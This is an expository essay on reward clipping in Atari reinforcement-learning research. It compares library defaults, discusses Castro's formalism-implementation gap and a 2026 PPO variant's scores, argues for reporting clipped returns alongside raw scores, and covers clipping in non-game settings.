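Researchers who train Atari agents today may clip rewards simply because their software does so by default. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, lists the defaults of several popular libraries. The table below combines his list with the libraries' code and documentation, which contradict his list on Gymnasium.

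| Software | Clips rewards by default | Ends a training game when the agent loses a life |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Yes | No |
| Stable-Baselines3 | Yes | Yes |
| CleanRL | Yes | Yes |
| Gymnasium's Atari wrapper | No | No |
| EnvPool | No | No |

Dopamine is a research framework that Castro helped write. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL offer ready-made agents, and Gymnasium provides a common interface between agents and games. All of them use wrappers, layers of code that change what passes between the agent and the game.

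Stable-Baselines3's Atari wrappers (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*) add up the points from four frames before clipping the total, as DQN does. CleanRL uses the same wrappers.

Castro also lists Gymnasium as clipping by default, but the Atari wrapper in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing* has no clipping setting and passes on the points unchanged. Users who want clipping must add a separate wrapper, ClipReward, which has no preset limits, according to the Farama Foundation's *Reward Wrappers*. If they put ClipReward inside the Atari wrapper instead of around it, each frame's reward is clipped separately, so one decision can earn a reward of up to 4.

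Castro's entry may refer to a faster interface that runs many games at once. The example in the Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* turns reward clipping off to match Gymnasium's wrapper, so clipping is presumably on by default. EnvPool, a similar tool, leaves it off by default. Two papers that both mention "standard Atari preprocessing" could therefore have trained their agents on different rewards.

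Some software clips rewards even though it includes a method meant to make clipping unnecessary. LightZero, a toolkit for agents that plan by searching ahead, compresses its targets with the function h, which Pohlen and colleagues used to train on raw rewards. The user marintoro (2024) asked in *Clipping reward in Atari while using invertible transform* why LightZero's Atari settings also clip rewards. The function h can't recover the size of a reward after clipping has removed it.

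### A clipped agent from 2026

In *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) trained a version of PPO that gets a small bonus for actions it used often in its best episodes. The agent learns from rewards clipped to −1, 0 or +1, but all the published scores are raw. With one training run per game, its median human-normalized score over 49 games was 148.4%.

The agent did much worse than that in some games where clipping might matter. It scored 4,257 in Ms. Pac-Man (59%) and 63 in Bowling (29%), still below the 90 a bowler can reach without a strike or spare. In Time Pilot it scored 5,530 (118%). The paper's comparison with DQN is unreliable because it lists DQN's Ms. Pac-Man score as 1,016, while DeepMind reported 2,311.

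Information about the size of rewards might still reach this agent through the bonus. The method chooses the best games by total reward, and if that means the raw score, games in which the agent ate many ghosts would rank highly. But the bonus could hardly teach the agent to chase ghosts, because it depends only on how often the agent took each joystick action, not on where it took them.

The agent also repeats each action for 16 frames instead of four, because two layers of software each repeat it four times. Pham and colleagues disclose this. Stable-Baselines3 warns users against this setup, and Gymnasium's wrapper stops with an error when both layers repeat actions.

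If the agent clips after adding up the points, as is usual, each clipped reward covers more than a quarter of a second. Ms. Pac-Man could eat several dots in that time, and the agent would receive a reward of only 1. The discount factor is still 0.99 per decision, so a reward's weight halves about every 18 seconds of play, compared with every 4.6 seconds for DQN. The two agents therefore maximize somewhat different things, even though both clip rewards.

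Clipping also appears in research that doesn't introduce new agents. Castro ran his 2025 experiments with DQN in Dopamine, so his agents probably trained on clipped rewards.

### Agents that don't clip

MuZero and DreamerV3, two well-known agents that learn a model of the game, train on unclipped rewards, as do R2D2, Spectral DQN and the Pop-Art versions of Double DQN and IMPALA. DeepMind's MuZero uses its model to plan ahead and compresses both its value and reward predictions, much as Pohlen and colleagues' agent compresses its Q-values. DreamerV3 trains on play simulated by its model and uses symlog to handle large values.

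### Castro's argument about the decision problem

Papers on reinforcement learning usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that specifies the possible states and actions, how the task starts, how actions change the state, and the reward for each action in each state. Castro argues that researchers often don't explain clearly how this model corresponds to the software they run. A result may then depend on choices that the model in the paper doesn't include.

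One of his examples is reward clipping, which he calls a case of "partially observable rewards" because the agent can't see part of the information that determines the score.

That description fits if the task is to maximize the score. But the clipped game is also a complete decision problem, in which a dot and a ghost are worth the same, and an agent that solves it isn't missing anything. The trouble comes when a paper describes the original problem, trains an agent on the clipped one, and then uses the raw score as evidence of how well the algorithm solves the original.

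Discounting creates a similar mismatch, because agents train on discounted rewards but papers report undiscounted scores. Castro asks researchers to state the discount factor used for training and the one used for evaluation, which is normally 1.

He also trained DQN with and without ending the game when the agent loses a life, running each setting five times, and found that this choice could greatly affect the results. His other experiments varied how many frames the agent skipped, how many it saw at once and which actions it could take. He didn't vary reward clipping, so his point about it is based on reasoning rather than a measured effect.

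Castro's first recommendation is to "be explicit about the mapping between formalism and implementation", which means specifying the decision process, publishing the code, and listing the library versions and all the settings. He acknowledges that clipping lets researchers use the same settings across games, and he doesn't ask them to stop using it.

One sentence would cover most of what readers need to know about a DQN-style agent's reward: "The agent maximizes the discounted sum of the signs of score changes, each measured over four frames, and we report the undiscounted raw score." Pham and colleagues give most of this information in their supplement, including the clipping rule, the 16-frame action repeat and the discount factor.

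### What a raw score leaves out

A raw score measures how well an agent plays by the game's own standard, so it is the right number for comparing the agent with a human player or another agent. But an agent trained on clipped rewards may score low because it learned poorly, or because it learned to collect many small rewards when the game favors a few large ones.

Reporting the clipped return beside the raw score would help to tell these apart. The following numbers are invented. They describe an average game of Ms. Pac-Man for three agents, assuming that every scoring event falls in a separate decision:

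| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rewards | Clipped | Clipped | Raw |
| Dots, 10 points each | 70 | 180 | 110 |
| Energy pills, 50 points each | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ghosts worth 200 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Ghosts worth 400 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Ghosts worth 800 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Raw score** | **2,000** | **2,000** | **4,100** |
| **Clipped return, without discounting** | **76** | **184** | **122** |

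Agents A and B have the same raw score, but B collects more than twice as many rewards. B also collects 50% more rewards than agent C, which scores twice as many points. Agent B has learned its training goal well, so its designers should change the reward if they want a higher score. Agent A does badly even on its training goal, so its designers should first look for a problem with exploration, the network or the training settings.

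Researchers need a comparison like agent C to interpret a clipped return, because nobody knows the highest possible value in most games. They could also plot the clipped return and the raw score during training. If an agent's clipped return rose from 120 to 184 while its raw score fell from 2,600 to 2,000, it would be getting worse at the game even as it improved at its training goal.

An undiscounted count still isn't exactly what the agent maximizes. An agent with a short horizon might take a few quick rewards and lose the chance of many later ones, which would lower its count even if it had learned its training goal perfectly. Researchers could check for this by also reporting the average discounted clipped return from the situations the agent meets during play.

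These numbers would be easy to collect. Stable-Baselines3 clips rewards as the last step, so a program could record the raw points just before clipping and the clipped rewards just after, in the same test games.

Pham and colleagues report raw and human-normalized scores, but not clipped returns. DeepMind came closer to reporting clipped returns in 2015 by plotting average Q-values and average scores for two games, but Q-values are predictions and can't replace a count of the rewards the agent collected.

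Chance is another possible cause of a low score. Pham and colleagues trained their agent three times on Ms. Pac-Man without the bonus, and it got human-normalized scores of 41%, 71% and 80%, or about 3,000, 5,000 and 5,600 points. All three runs used the same clipping rule, so clipping alone can't explain the spread. The clipped returns would help show whether the better runs scored more often or earned more points each time.

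A median over many games makes these differences even harder to see. When Pham and colleagues added seven games to their set of 49, the agent's median fell from 148.4% to 127.5%, although its play in the original games hadn't changed. Castro recommends paying less attention to such summary scores and analyzing each game separately. This is especially useful for clipped agents, because clipping affects some games much more than others.

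### Warnings about clipping outside games

Atari's designers chose point values to entertain players, but in other settings the size of a reward may represent money or harm. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) warns that clipping can hide important trade-offs in healthcare, drone control and network management if engineers use it without understanding the goal.

Suppose a phone network's controller loses 1 point for each dropped call and 10,000 points for a citywide outage. Clipping reduces the outage penalty to 1 point, so to maximize its clipped score, the controller should choose one outage over two calls dropped at separate moments.

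*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also warns that agents trained with clipped rewards pursue frequent rewards rather than a high total, and presents Pop-Art as an alternative.

A milder form of clipping can be useful outside games. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, a 2026 paper, describes experiments with a Franka robot arm and a Pendubot (a two-link arm with only one powered joint). The reward included a penalty for moving too fast. Rare moments of very high speed produced penalties so large that they dominated the training of the critic, which predicts returns.

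The researchers capped the velocity term at 4 and left the rest of the reward unchanged. In tests with five training runs per setting, the cap restored much of the performance where the uncapped penalty had caused failures, and it didn't hurt performance where the penalty was already small enough.

This supports the reason DQN's designers gave for clipping, since limiting extreme values made learning easier. But the cap keeps more information than DQN's rule. It leaves velocity terms of 1, 2 and 3 different and makes only those above 4 equal, while DQN's rule would turn them all into 1. The cap also applies only to a secondary penalty, so the robot still receives the full reward for its main task of keeping the arm stable.
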